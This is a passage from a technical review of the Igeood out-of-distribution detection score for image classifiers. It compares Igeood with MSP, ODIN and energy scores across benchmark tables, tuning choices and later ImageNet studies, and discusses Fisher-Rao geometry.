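iSUN is itself OOD data for all six classifiers. Igeood doesn't need OOD images to compute a score, as Gomes and colleagues point out, but the published black-box results did use them to choose the temperature. A developer without such images would have to set the temperature some other way and might get worse results. Tuning on scenes may also help the three tuned scores on LSUN and Places365, an advantage that MSP does not have.

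### Results from the outputs alone

Each cell gives TNR at 95% TPR, followed by AUROC, both in percent and averaged over the eight test sets.

| Classifier | MSP | ODIN | Energy | Igeood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 52.5 / 91.8 | 66.8 / 92.8 | 65.3 / 92.1 | 65.6 / 92.3 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 15.9 / 69.1 | 20.5 / 71.6 | 20.3 / 71.6 | 20.7 / 73.2 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 68.4 / 92.3 | 68.8 / 87.3 | 70.2 / 90.1 | 72.1 / 90.9 |
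| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 41.7 / 89.6 | 51.9 / 90.4 | 56.3 / 90.4 | 56.7 / 90.5 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 15.0 / 74.0 | 16.0 / 75.2 | 16.3 / 75.5 | 16.4 / 75.5 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 76.2 / 92.2 | 77.7 / 91.4 | 78.0 / 91.4 | 78.3 / 91.7 |
| Average | 44.9 / 84.8 | 50.3 / 84.8 | 51.1 / 85.2 | 51.6 / 85.7 |

The choice of classifier affects detection far more than the choice of score. Igeood flags 78.3% of OOD images with the SVHN ResNet and 16.4% with the CIFAR-100 ResNet. Its lead over MSP is 13 and 15 points with the two CIFAR-10 classifiers and at most 5 points with the other four.

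Igeood has the highest TNR for five of the six classifiers. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, its TNR is 1.2 points lower than ODIN's. It also has a lower AUROC than plain MSP with both SVHN classifiers, even though it flags more OOD images at the 95% threshold.

The lead over energy is uneven too. It is 1.9 points for the SVHN DenseNet and averages 0.3 points for the other five classifiers.

ODIN's result for the SVHN DenseNet is doubtful. Gomes and colleagues list its tuned temperature as 1. At that temperature, ODIN without the nudge is identical to MSP, but they report an AUROC of 87.3% for ODIN and 92.3% for MSP. If the listed temperature is right and 92.3% is the correct AUROC for both, ODIN's average would rise to 85.6%, almost the same as Igeood's 85.7%.

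The overall averages also differ between the appendix and the main results. The appendix gives TNRs of 46.0% for MSP, 51.6% for ODIN, 52.1% for energy and 52.6% for Igeood, about a percentage point higher than the main results. Igeood's lead over energy is half a point in both.

### Noise, textures and street characters

The CIFAR-100 DenseNet has the most extreme failure. These are its TNRs on each test set, in percent, from the detailed results of Gomes and colleagues.

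| Test set | MSP | ODIN | Energy | Igeood | Igeood minus energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chars74K | 15.1 | 17.8 | 17.0 | 17.2 | +0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.7 | 18.1 | 17.1 | 17.0 | −0.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 16.7 | 24.7 | 25.0 | 25.7 | +0.7 |
| LSUN | 15.5 | 23.2 | 24.2 | 25.4 | +1.2 |
| Places365 | 18.8 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 20.6 | 0.0 |
| SVHN | 25.7 | 36.4 | 36.5 | 36.7 | +0.2 |
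| Textures | 18.0 | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.8 | +0.6 |

None of the four scores caught any noise. Gomes and colleagues made the noise by drawing each pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1, then clipping it to the range from 0 to 1. About six in ten values end up at exactly 0 or 1, so the images are harsh speckle that looks nothing like a photograph. They describe this kind of data as an easy benchmark, and it was easy for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, where Igeood flagged 99.9% of it.

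The AUROCs on noise for the CIFAR-100 DenseNet are 30.2% for MSP, 19.4% for ODIN, 19.5% for energy and 30.7% for Igeood. All four scores therefore usually ranked noise as *more* in-distribution than real CIFAR-100 photographs. The problem must be in the network's outputs, because scores with different formulas failed in the same direction. Hein and colleagues warned about this kind of confidence on inputs far from the training data.

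This failure also inflates Igeood's advantage. Its average AUROC for this classifier is 1.6 points higher than energy's, but most of that gap comes from doing less badly on the noise images. Without them, the averages would be 79.3% for Igeood and 79.0% for energy.

With the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, Igeood does poorly on textures. It flags 35.6% of them, fewer than MSP (40.5%) or ODIN (42.1%). But it flags 87.8% of Tiny-ImageNet inputs, compared with 59.4% for MSP. Energy's results are nearly the same as Igeood's, with 34.9% on textures and 88.0% on Tiny-ImageNet. A developer who expected unfamiliar textures would have been better off with MSP, despite its much lower average.

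With both SVHN classifiers, Igeood's lowest TNR is on Chars74K, at 47.9% for the DenseNet and 58.5% for the ResNet. This is probably partly due to the test set. Its 62 classes are the upper- and lower-case letters and the ten digits, and an SVHN classifier is trained to recognise digits in street photographs. Accepting a photographed "7" counts as an error in this test, though it may be the right decision.

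### Low temperatures for Igeood, high ones for ODIN

Gomes and colleagues report these tuned temperatures for the black-box setting.

| Classifier | ODIN | Energy | Igeood |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 1,000 | 1.7 | 1 |

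ODIN's usual temperature of 1,000 is the highest the search allowed, but this matters little because ODIN's results barely change above about 100. Igeood's best temperature for two of the ResNets is 1, the lowest allowed, so a lower one might have worked better for them.

For the three classifiers with Igeood temperatures of 1 or 1.1, the class centroids may contribute very little, because they are probably close to one-hot. Gomes and colleagues do not report the same test with exactly one-hot centroids, which would have shown whether estimating the centroids was worth the effort.

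Energy and Igeood work best at similar temperatures and flag similar shares of most test sets. Energy uses the overall level of the logits, but this gave it no visible advantage on these six classifiers.

### Adding the input nudge

In the grey-box setting, where the detector can slightly alter each image before scoring it, ODIN has the best averages. Its average TNR rises from 50.3% to 55.8%, while energy's rises from 51.1% to 54.4% and Igeood's from 51.6% to 54.9%. The average AUROCs are 86.1% for ODIN, 85.2% for energy and 85.7% for Igeood.

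| Classifier | ODIN with nudge | Energy with nudge | Igeood with nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 25.5 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 75.4 | 70.6 | 72.4 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 57.3 | 57.7 | 57.8 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 31.1 | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 78.5 | 78.5 | 78.8 |

Gomes and colleagues write that ODIN beats Igeood by less than 1% in a few benchmarks. This fits the average gap of 0.9 points but understates the gaps for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet (1.5 points) and the SVHN DenseNet (3.0 points).

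Most of Igeood's own improvement comes from the CIFAR-100 ResNet, where the nudge raises TNR from 16.4% to 30.2%. For the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, TNR falls slightly, from 65.6% to 65.3%. Even the ResNet's benefit depends on the test set. The share of noise images flagged rises from 0.6% to 74.3%, which accounts for two thirds of the gain, but the share falls from 16.9% to 10.1% on Places365 and from 13.3% to 10.6% on SVHN. The nudge size and temperature that suited iSUN evidently did not suit every other kind of image.

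### Is it the geometry or the summing?

Gomes and colleagues tested Igeood's choice of distance and its use of a sum separately. They replaced the Fisher-Rao distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, both when estimating the centroids and when scoring images, and replaced the sum with the minimum. The table gives the average TNR at 95% TPR.

| Classifier | Fisher-Rao sum (Igeood) | Fisher-Rao minimum | KL sum | KL minimum |
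|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 65.6 | 61.4 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 20.7 | 17.6 | 20.6 | 16.8 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 72.1 | 71.4 | 71.5 | 62.3 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 56.7 | 48.9 | 55.8 | 45.6 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 16.4 | 15.0 | 16.4 | 12.8 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 78.3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 66.3 |
| Average | 51.6 | 48.7 | 51.3 | 44.8 |

Summing matters more than the choice between KL and Fisher-Rao. With the Fisher-Rao distance, replacing the minimum with the sum adds 2.9 points on average. Replacing KL with Fisher-Rao in a detector that already sums adds only 0.3 points. Igeood's lead over ODIN and energy therefore depends on the summing, because the Fisher-Rao minimum score averages 48.7%, below both.

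Fisher-Rao's advantage over KL is small but fairly consistent. The Fisher-Rao sum is better in 33 of the 48 combinations of classifier and test set, the KL sum is better in 12, and they tie in three. The largest lead for Fisher-Rao is 2.2 points.

The choice of distance matters more for detectors that use the nearest centroid. For these, Fisher-Rao is 3.9 points better than KL on average and about 12 points better for the SVHN ResNet. This may be because KL is sensitive to tiny probabilities. For the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, however, KL is 3.9 points better.

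With that classifier, the Fisher-Rao minimum score flags 47% of textures and the KL minimum 51%, while both sums flag only about 35%. On Tiny-ImageNet, both sums do better, flagging 88%, compared with 74% and 72% for the minimums. The sum score tends to accept outputs in which two classes share most of the probability. This would explain the lower detection rate on textures if they often produce such outputs, but Gomes and colleagues did not examine whether they do.

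Gomes and colleagues list tuned temperatures for Igeood but not for the other three versions. If all four used Igeood's temperatures, the comparison favoured the Fisher-Rao sum. The researchers also did not try summing Hellinger distances, which use the same overlap between distributions without the arccosine. The results therefore show a slight advantage over KL, but not that the length of the shortest path is better than other measures of overlap.

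### Could half a point be chance?

For the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, Gomes and colleagues report an average TNR of 20.7 ± 9.8 for Igeood and 20.3 ± 9.6 for energy. The 9.8 is the standard deviation of Igeood's results across the eight test sets, and it is large mainly because some sets are much harder than others. Both scores fail to detect noise, for example, and both do best on SVHN. The large spread alone therefore doesn't make the 0.4-point gap between the averages meaningless.

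Both scores were tested on the same sets, so the right comparison uses the differences in the last column of the earlier table. These average 0.35 points, with a standard deviation of only 0.45 because a set that is hard for one score is usually hard for the other. If the eight sets were a random sample of OOD data, the standard error of the average difference would be $0.45/\sqrt{8}$, or 0.16 points, and the lead would be about twice its standard error.

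This calculation still favors Igeood too much, because researchers chose the eight sets by hand, two of the sets show similar scenes, and all the results come from one trained network. The order might reverse with a new network.

Gomes and colleagues tested how much the results depend on the particular trained network by training DenseNet on CIFAR-10 five times with different random seeds. The five networks had almost the same accuracy (mean 94.58%, standard deviation 0.13), but their OOD detection performance varied far more. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of that performance across the five networks for each test set.

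| Test set | MSP | ODIN | Energy | Igeood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chars74K | 34.1 ± 21 | 54.3 ± 20 | 59.0 ± 14 | 59.4 ± 14 |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.1 ± 0.5 | 47.8 ± 1.4 | 44.8 ± 2.3 | 45.2 ± 2.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 42.7 ± 49 | 74.0 ± 28 | 79.6 ± 23 | 80.2 ± 23 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 50.6 ± 4.3 | 76.1 ± 4.4 | 78.3 ± 5.0 | 78.4 ± 5.0 |
| LSUN | 58.0 ± 3.6 | 85.2 ± 3.5 | 87.3 ± 4.7 | 87.5 ± 4.5 |
| SVHN | 36.0 ± 3.0 | 48.1 ± 7.1 | 46.1 ± 9.9 | 46.5 ± 9.6 |
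| Textures | 35.6 ± 1.7 | 38.2 ± 1.4 | 33.3 ± 2.8 | 34.0 ± 2.6 |

On Places365, the eighth set, ODIN averaged 54.2%, energy 52.7% and Igeood 53.2%. Over all eight sets, MSP averaged 41.7%, ODIN 59.7%, energy 60.1% and Igeood 60.6%.

MSP's standard deviation on noise was 49 points across the five networks, so some networks must have flagged most of the noise and others hardly any. A researcher who trained only one network could have concluded that noise was very easy to detect or nearly impossible, depending on the network.

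Igeood's average is higher than energy's on all eight test sets, by 0.1 to 0.7 points, which supports a real but very small advantage on this kind of network. The comparison with ODIN is less consistent. ODIN beat Igeood by 1.2 points on the original CIFAR-10 DenseNet, but Igeood is 0.9 points ahead on average over the retrained ones. ODIN is still better on CIFAR-100, Places365, SVHN and textures.

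Gomes and colleagues report spreads of 8.3 points for energy's overall average and 8.0 for Igeood's. These match the average of the eight per-set standard deviations, so they describe how much results on a typical test set vary between seeds, not the standard error of the difference between the two methods. For example, if energy scored 50.0% on one network and 70.0% on another, while Igeood scored 50.5% and 70.5%, each method's scores would have a standard deviation of about 14 points, but Igeood would lead by exactly half a point both times. Calculating the uncertainty of the actual lead requires the difference for each of the five networks, which the published averages do not include.

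Igeood flagged 65.6% of OOD images with the original CIFAR-10 DenseNet, but an average of 60.6% with the five copies retrained from different random seeds. That difference is about ten times as large as the gain from switching from energy to Igeood.

### Tuning on other data

The Fisher-Rao score's lead over the energy score nearly disappears when the temperature is tuned on OOD sets other than those used for testing. Gomes and colleagues repeated the test on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet nine times, each time tuning on a different one of nine OOD sets and testing on the other eight.

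| Tuning set | MSP | ODIN | Energy | Igeood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iSUN | 52.5 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Chars74K | 55.0 | 70.8 | 71.1 | 71.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.4 | 68.6 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 49.4 | 62.8 | 65.6 | 63.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 53.0 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 63.5 |
| LSUN | 52.1 | 63.9 | 63.7 | 63.6 |
| Places365 | 55.3 | 68.5 | 69.0 | 71.8 |
| SVHN | 55.4 | 68.7 | 69.3 | 69.5 |
| Textures | 55.4 | 71.2 | 73.1 | 71.4 |
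| Average | 53.7 | 67.1 | 67.9 | 68.0 |

Igeood does better than energy for five tuning sets and worse for four, with an average lead of 0.1 points. The gap ranges from 2.9 points in favour of Igeood to 2.2 points in favour of energy. If a developer has to pick one tuning set without knowing what OOD inputs to expect, either method could turn out better. With the nudge, the averages are 69.3% for ODIN, 68.4% for energy and 69.0% for Igeood.

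Comparing the rows doesn't reveal which tuning set is best, because the test sets change too. MSP's average ranges from 49.4% to 55.4% even though it has nothing to tune. Its average is lowest when the tuning set is noise, which removes the easiest images for this network from the test.

The iSUN row should match the main results for the same network, but only the MSP and Igeood figures do. ODIN has 64.3% in the iSUN row and 66.8% in the main results, and energy has 64.9% and 65.3%. As a result, ODIN beats Igeood in the main results but loses to it in the iSUN row. The difference between ODIN's two figures is larger than most of the gaps between the tuned scores in the study.

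### The claim to outperform the state of the art

In the black-box setting, the output-only Igeood score is clearly better than MSP at the 95% threshold and slightly better than ODIN and energy on average. In the grey-box setting, it is worse than ODIN. The abstract's claim that Igeood outperforms competing state-of-the-art methods across various networks and datasets is therefore too strong for this score. The body of the paper describes the output-level versions as "competitive" and reports a black-box improvement of less than 1%.

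The abstract's claim is based mainly on results from the full method, which also uses the network's hidden layers and beat its main rival by a much wider margin in that setting. For the hidden layers, the method applies a different Fisher-Rao formula, for normal distributions, to information that softmax outputs do not contain. Its success is therefore not evidence that the distance between softmax outputs is a better OOD score.

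## Do the results carry over to newer models and harder tests?

On most of the 1,000-class ImageNet classifiers tested so far, Igeood flags more OOD images than maximum softmax probability (MSP). Its small but steady lead over the energy score has not carried over to these classifiers, and it does much better than energy on some networks and much worse on others. The maximum logit, which needs no centroids, does about as well as Igeood.

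These results come from two comparisons co-written by Igeood's first author, who later published as Eduardo Dadalto. A limited search found no test of the output-level score by an independent group.

### Five ImageNet classifiers

In *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues (2023) used Igeood as a baseline for a new detector that follows each image through the classifier's hidden layers. They tested five pretrained classifiers on four OOD sets: iNaturalist, Textures and two sets of scenes. Each table cell gives TNR at 95% TPR, then AUROC, both as percentages averaged over the four sets.

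| Classifier | MSP | Energy | Maximum logit | KL matching | Igeood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 35.0 / 82.8 | 42.3 / 87.0 | 42.0 / 87.0 | 34.1 / 82.9 | 37.6 / 85.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 36.9 / 82.7 | 49.6 / 87.7 | 46.6 / 87.1 | 33.1 / 82.7 | 39.5 / 85.4 |
| MobileNetV3 | 29.5 / 81.8 | 24.5 / 78.6 | 30.2 / 81.0 | 29.7 / 82.2 | 28.7 / 81.3 |
| BiT-S-101 | 27.0 / 81.7 | 29.0 / 83.3 | 45.7 / 83.4 | 40.6 / 84.7 | 47.9 / 85.3 |
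| ViT-B-16 | 38.3 / 83.1 | 32.6 / 74.3 | 54.0 / 85.7 | 43.6 / 86.6 | 58.8 / 86.8 |
| Average | 33.3 / 82.4 | 35.6 / 82.2 | 43.7 / 84.8 | 36.2 / 83.8 | 42.5 / 84.9 |

Igeood's best result is on ViT-B-16, a vision transformer, a type of network the 2022 experiments did not include. It flagged 58.8% of the OOD images, more than any other detector in the comparison, including those that use hidden layers. On ResNet-50 it flagged only 37.6%, while the new hidden-layer detector flagged 74.5%.

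In 2022, Igeood's average TNR was within two points of energy's on every classifier. Here it is 26 points higher on the ViT and 10 points lower on DenseNet-121. Most of the lead on the ViT is due to energy's low score there, since the maximum logit also reaches 54.0%.

Two details make the table less reliable. The researchers ran the energy detector at a temperature of 1 but do not give Igeood's temperature, so Igeood may have benefited from tuning. In the BiT-S-101 results, two unrelated hidden-layer detectors have identical figures in every column, so at least one of those rows must be wrong.

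### Similar classes and different ones

OOD test images are called near-OOD if they show things similar to the known classes, such as a dog breed that the classifier never learned, and far-OOD if they show something quite different, such as a texture. OpenOOD, a widely used test suite, sorts the test sets for the CIFAR datasets into these two groups by image content. ImageNet's classes are too varied for that, so OpenOOD sorts its test sets by how hard the images are to detect, according to *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Scores on ImageNet's near-OOD sets are therefore lower partly because the harder sets were put in that group.

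The four researchers who developed Igeood tested it on both kinds of data. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 detectors on a ResNet-50, using subsets of eight OOD collections from which annotators had removed images of ImageNet classes. The table gives AUROC in percent for each of the three near-OOD sets, then the averages for the three near and five far sets.

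| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | Species | Near average | Far average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 75.5 | 79.9 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 85.6 |
| KL matching | 73.9 | 80.7 | 86.1 | 80.2 | 86.7 |
| ODIN | 72.9 | 80.3 | 83.9 | 79.0 | 89.2 |
| Energy | 72.1 | 79.6 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 89.0 |
| Igeood | 71.4 | 80.1 | 83.0 | 78.2 | 88.7 |

Igeood is 3.1 points better than MSP on far-OOD images and 1.8 points worse on near-OOD ones. It averages 84.7% over all eight sets and ranks sixth of the 14 detectors. The best single detector, which compares directions in a hidden layer, averages 88.4%.

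Neither comparison specifies which version of Igeood it used, though the 2024 one probably used the output-level version. Dadalto and colleagues also tracked each score's moving average over a stream of increasingly corrupted photographs to see whether it followed the classifier's accuracy. Igeood's correlation with accuracy was 0.95, among the highest, and they describe the top performers as scores based on softmax and logit outputs.

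They also combined all 14 detectors. For each detector, they computed the share of in-distribution images that score no higher than the new image, $p_i$, and added these shares up on a logarithmic scale:

$$s = -2\sum_{i=1}^{14}\log p_i$$

A single very small $p_i$ can make the total large, so one detector can be enough to flag an input. The combination reached an average AUROC of 89.8%, 1.4 points above the best single detector. The researchers used the test data to find the best four detectors to combine. Igeood was not among them for the overall average, an easy set or a hard set, so other scores seem to cover what it detects.

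### What a thousand classes do to the sum

A likely reason for the weakness on near-OOD images is that the sum score becomes more sensitive to tiny probabilities as the number of classes grows. No published Igeood experiment varies only the number of classes, so this explanation is based on the formulas.

Suppose all the centroids are one-hot. With a thousand classes, the sum score is 999π, or 3,138, for a one-hot output and 3,078 for a uniform one. This range is 1.9% of the maximum, compared with 12% for ten classes, because almost every distance is close to π for every image. A narrow range is harmless in itself, but the ranking of outputs also changes. The table shows how far three outputs fall below the maximum sum. An input with a larger drop is more likely to be flagged as out-of-distribution.

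| Output | MSP | Drop, 10 classes | Drop, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split between two classes | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Even split between four classes | 0.25 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.99 on one class, the rest spread evenly | 0.99 | 0.40 | 6.12 |

The four-way split looks more suspicious than the confident output with ten classes, but far less suspicious with a thousand, because the confident output's remaining 1% is then spread over 999 classes, each of which lowers the sum a little. An unknown dog that the classifier divides between four known breeds would then easily pass as in-distribution. Real centroids are softer than one-hot, and a higher temperature would change the numbers, but the near-OOD results on ResNet-50 are in line with this calculation.

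The centroids are also harder to estimate for ImageNet. Each has 999 degrees of freedom, and there are about 1,281 training images per class, or 1.3 per degree of freedom. The ratio is 5 for CIFAR-100, which has 500 images per class, and 556 for CIFAR-10, which has 5,000. The probabilities of unrelated classes, which dominate the sum, are likely to be the least certain part of each centroid.

Gradient descent also needs more updates with a thousand classes, because the starting centroid gives its own class a probability of only 0.0027, compared with 0.23 with ten classes. If all the training outputs of a class were one-hot, raising that probability to 0.5 at $T=1$ with a learning rate of 0.1 would take about 23 updates with ten classes and about 380 with a thousand. With a learning rate of 0.01, it would take about 3,800 updates with a thousand classes. Whether the 100 passes that Gomes and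 colleagues specify are enough for ImageNet depends on the learning rate and on how many updates each centroid gets per pass.

### How Igeood's relatives do on newer networks

Other scores that use the same outputs give indirect evidence. OpenOOD v1.5, released in 2023, tested several of them on a ResNet-50. On near-OOD images, MSP, energy, the maximum logit and KL matching all had AUROCs between 75.9% and 76.6%. On far-OOD images, MSP reached 85.2%, KL matching 87.6%, energy 89.5% and the maximum logit 89.6%.

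This ranking did not hold on other networks. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) tested the same scores on 11 ImageNet classifiers and on six CIFAR-100 architectures that they trained themselves. They also tested GEN and Mahalanobis++, a detector that measures how far an image's hidden features are from each class's average, allowing for how much those features normally vary. The table gives average AUROCs in percent.

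| Score | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.2 | 85.2 | 78.1 | 75.0 |
| Maximum logit | 75.5 | 84.4 | 78.6 | 76.8 |
| Energy | 71.8 | 78.5 | 78.5 | 77.0 |
| KL matching | 77.3 | 88.5 | 77.8 | 76.0 |
| GEN | 79.9 | 90.1 | 78.9 | 77.2 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 79.9 | 92.3 | 75.4 | 81.2 |

The energy score went from beating MSP on far-OOD images to trailing it by almost seven points. Its average over the ImageNet test sets ranged from 52.5% on one network to 90.4% on another. Igeood's near-tie with energy in 2022 is therefore weak evidence of how either would do on a newer classifier.

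The results for GEN and KL matching are more encouraging for Igeood. GEN is the best output-only score in all four columns, and it ranked outputs much as Igeood's sum score did in the ten-class example. However, Lee and Kang chose GEN's exponent using the test sets, which gives it an unfair advantage. KL matching gains almost nothing over MSP on ImageNet's near-OOD images but beats it by 3.3 points on the far-OOD images, so comparing outputs with class templates can help when there are many classes.

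Lee and Kang's version of KL matching scored 1.5 points lower than OpenOOD's on the near-OOD images for the same ResNet-50, while their results for MSP, energy and the maximum logit matched OpenOOD's to within 0.02. They attribute the gap to their templates, which came from training images instead of held-out ones. Igeood's centroids also come from training images. Estimating them from held-out images might help, but a thousand-class model would need a large held-out set.

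On the CIFAR-100 networks, every output-only score beats Mahalanobis++, which uses hidden-layer features, on near-OOD images but does worse on far-OOD ones. Hidden layers therefore do not always detect OOD inputs better than outputs do.

### Unknown classes from inside ImageNet

The hardest recent test uses OOD images from ImageNet itself. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) started from 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project could not assign to any of the thousand classes. Annotators examined each image using reverse image search, a language model's description and pictures of the most similar ImageNet classes. They kept 655 images that clearly show something outside the thousand classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. More than half of the 655 show a close relative of the class in the original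 label.

The researchers ran 21 detectors on eight classifiers, including very large recent ones. The lowest FPR95 was 64.4%, from a variant of Mahalanobis++ on DINOv3-7B, a network with 6.7 billion parameters. Even this combination accepted nearly two thirds of the unknown images. For each classifier, a score from the Mahalanobis family was the best or within 2.3 points of the best. Igeood was not tested, but related detectors were. The figures below are averages over the eight classifiers, in percent.

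| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.4 | 74.0 |
| KL matching | 79.9 | 74.7 |
| GEN | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| Maximum logit | 73.9 | 74.3 |
| Energy | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 70.3 | 79.6 |

Using the hidden layers helps only a little at this threshold. The best output-only score for each classifier is on average three points behind the best of all 21 detectors, and on SwinV2-B, energy is only 0.1 points behind. KL matching has the worst FPR95 in the table, so class templates do not help detect unknown classes this similar to known ones.

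With 655 images, the standard error of an FPR95 figure can reach two percentage points, so small differences between detectors could be due to chance. But the new images are clearly harder than NINCO. With EVA02-L, another of the eight classifiers, the best FPR95 was 16.9% on NINCO and 65.0% on the new images.

One possible reason is that the new images were collected by the same process as ImageNet. Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that OOD images from other sources may differ from ImageNet in ways unrelated to their content, and that detectors can use those differences.

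### Learning the dataset instead of the novelty

A detector fitted on OOD images can exploit such differences even more directly. Lee and Kang measured how much this inflates published results. They fitted each detector twice, once using half of the OOD test dataset and once using only other OOD datasets. Both versions then scored the same unseen images. The difference between the two AUROCs, which they call inflation, shows how much of the performance comes from having seen the test dataset.

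| What the researchers fitted | ImageNet: target seen | ImageNet: target unseen | Inflation, ImageNet | Inflation, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One constant | 89.9 | 89.4 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Weights for 13 summary scores | 92.1 | 90.2 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Weights for every hidden feature | 98.9 | 91.7 | 7.3 | 19.8 |

The last row would mislead a developer badly. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images, the first fit misses 5% of OOD images and the second misses 35%.

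The number of parameters is not the main cause of the inflation. Lee and Kang fitted weights to the distances between an image's hidden features and all the class averages, once with the distances in class order and once with them sorted by size. Both fits used the same distances, but sorting hid which class each one belonged to. Sorting cut inflation from 8.3 points to 3.1 on ImageNet and from 16.8 to 6.8 on CIFAR-100. With the distances in class order, a fit can learn, for example, that images from one OOD dataset tend to land near "spider web", which doesn't help with the next dataset.

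For fits that use a weighted sum, they derive the size of the effect:

$$\text{inflation} = \lVert\Delta\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the shift from the average in-distribution input to the average input of the target dataset, and $\theta$ is the angle between that shift and the average shift of the other OOD datasets. This scale measures separation in standard deviations instead of AUROC, and inflation on it is zero if all OOD datasets lie in the same direction. With 13 inputs that hide class identity, the average length of $\Delta$ was 1.61 and the average cosine of $\theta$ was 0.891, which gives about 0.18. With 13 inputs that reveal it, the average length was smaller, at 0.55, but the average cosine was also smaller, at 0.403, which gives about 0.33. Across 274 combinations of network and input type, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured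 inflation.

Gomes and colleagues tuned the output-level Igeood score's only fitted constant, its temperature, on a dataset outside their test sets. Lee and Kang tried a similar procedure, choosing one constant on the dataset that OpenOOD designates for validation. Inflation was −0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 points on CIFAR-100. Their constant was not a temperature, so the result may not apply to Igeood, but it gives little reason to think that tuning inflated Igeood's 2022 averages. The choice of tuning set can still change which score ranks higher, as it did in Igeood's own tests.

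The concern applies more to the full Igeood method, which uses OOD examples to learn how much weight to give each layer. Dadalto and colleagues (2023) criticise this approach for producing decision boundaries that fail on other kinds of OOD data. The output-level score has no such weights. It is a plain sum of the classes' distances, so it stays the same if two classes swap distances. Trying to improve the score by learning a separate weight for each class's distance would remove that protection.

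## Where else has Fisher-Rao geometry been used to detect unusual inputs?

Researchers have also applied Fisher-Rao geometry to a classifier's hidden layers, to the sensitivity of its predictions, and to the outputs of text generators. Only the work on text generators directly tested the distance between softmax outputs, and another divergence usually did better.

| Use | What the detector compares | With what | Same softmax distance? |
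|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | An image's hidden features | The typical features of each class | No |
| Local sensitivity | A prediction | The same prediction after a tiny change in the weights | Only for very small steps |
| Text generators | Next-token probabilities | A uniform distribution, or averages from training sentences | Yes |

### Hidden layers as Gaussian distributions

The full, white-box version of Igeood uses several hidden layers as well as the outputs. It averages each channel of a layer over the image, which gives 24 to 342 features per layer in DenseNet. Gomes and colleagues model these features with one Gaussian (normal) distribution per class. Each class has its own mean, but all classes share the same standard deviation for each feature. They ignore correlations between features.

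A one-dimensional Gaussian has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Fisher information gives a small change in them the squared length

$$ds^2 = \frac{d\mu^2 + 2\,d\sigma^2}{\sigma^2}$$

The same shift in the mean counts for less when $\sigma$ is large, because wide distributions overlap more. The shortest path between two Gaussians has length

$$\rho = \sqrt2\,\operatorname{arccosh}\left(1+\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2+2(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2}{4\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}\right)$$

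With several uncorrelated features, the total distance is the square root of the sum of the squared $\rho$ values. Unlike the softmax distance, this distance has no maximum. That may be why summing over classes did not help in the hidden layers, where Igeood uses the distance to the nearest class instead.

The usual alternative is the Mahalanobis distance, which for one feature is the gap between the means divided by the standard deviation. It can't detect a difference in spread alone. Two Gaussians with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 3 are 1.55 apart by Fisher-Rao distance but 0 apart by Mahalanobis distance. Gomes and colleagues use this kind of example to motivate their method, Igeood. But a single test image has no spread of its own, so when no OOD samples are available, Igeood gives it the standard deviation of the training features and doesn't use the supposed advantage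 of Fisher-Rao distance.

### When does it reduce to the Mahalanobis distance?

The Fisher-Rao distance between two Gaussians equals the Mahalanobis distance if the covariance stays fixed along the whole path. In one dimension, $d\sigma$ is then 0, so each step has length $|d\mu|/\sigma$, and these lengths add up to the Mahalanobis distance.

It is not enough for the two endpoints to have the same covariance. The shortest path can pass through wider Gaussians, where moving the mean costs less. The formula in Igeood allows this detour, so for equal standard deviations it gives

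$$\rho = 2\sqrt2\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\left(\frac{|\mu_1-\mu_2|}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

| Gap between means, in standard deviations | 1 | 3 | 10 | 100 |
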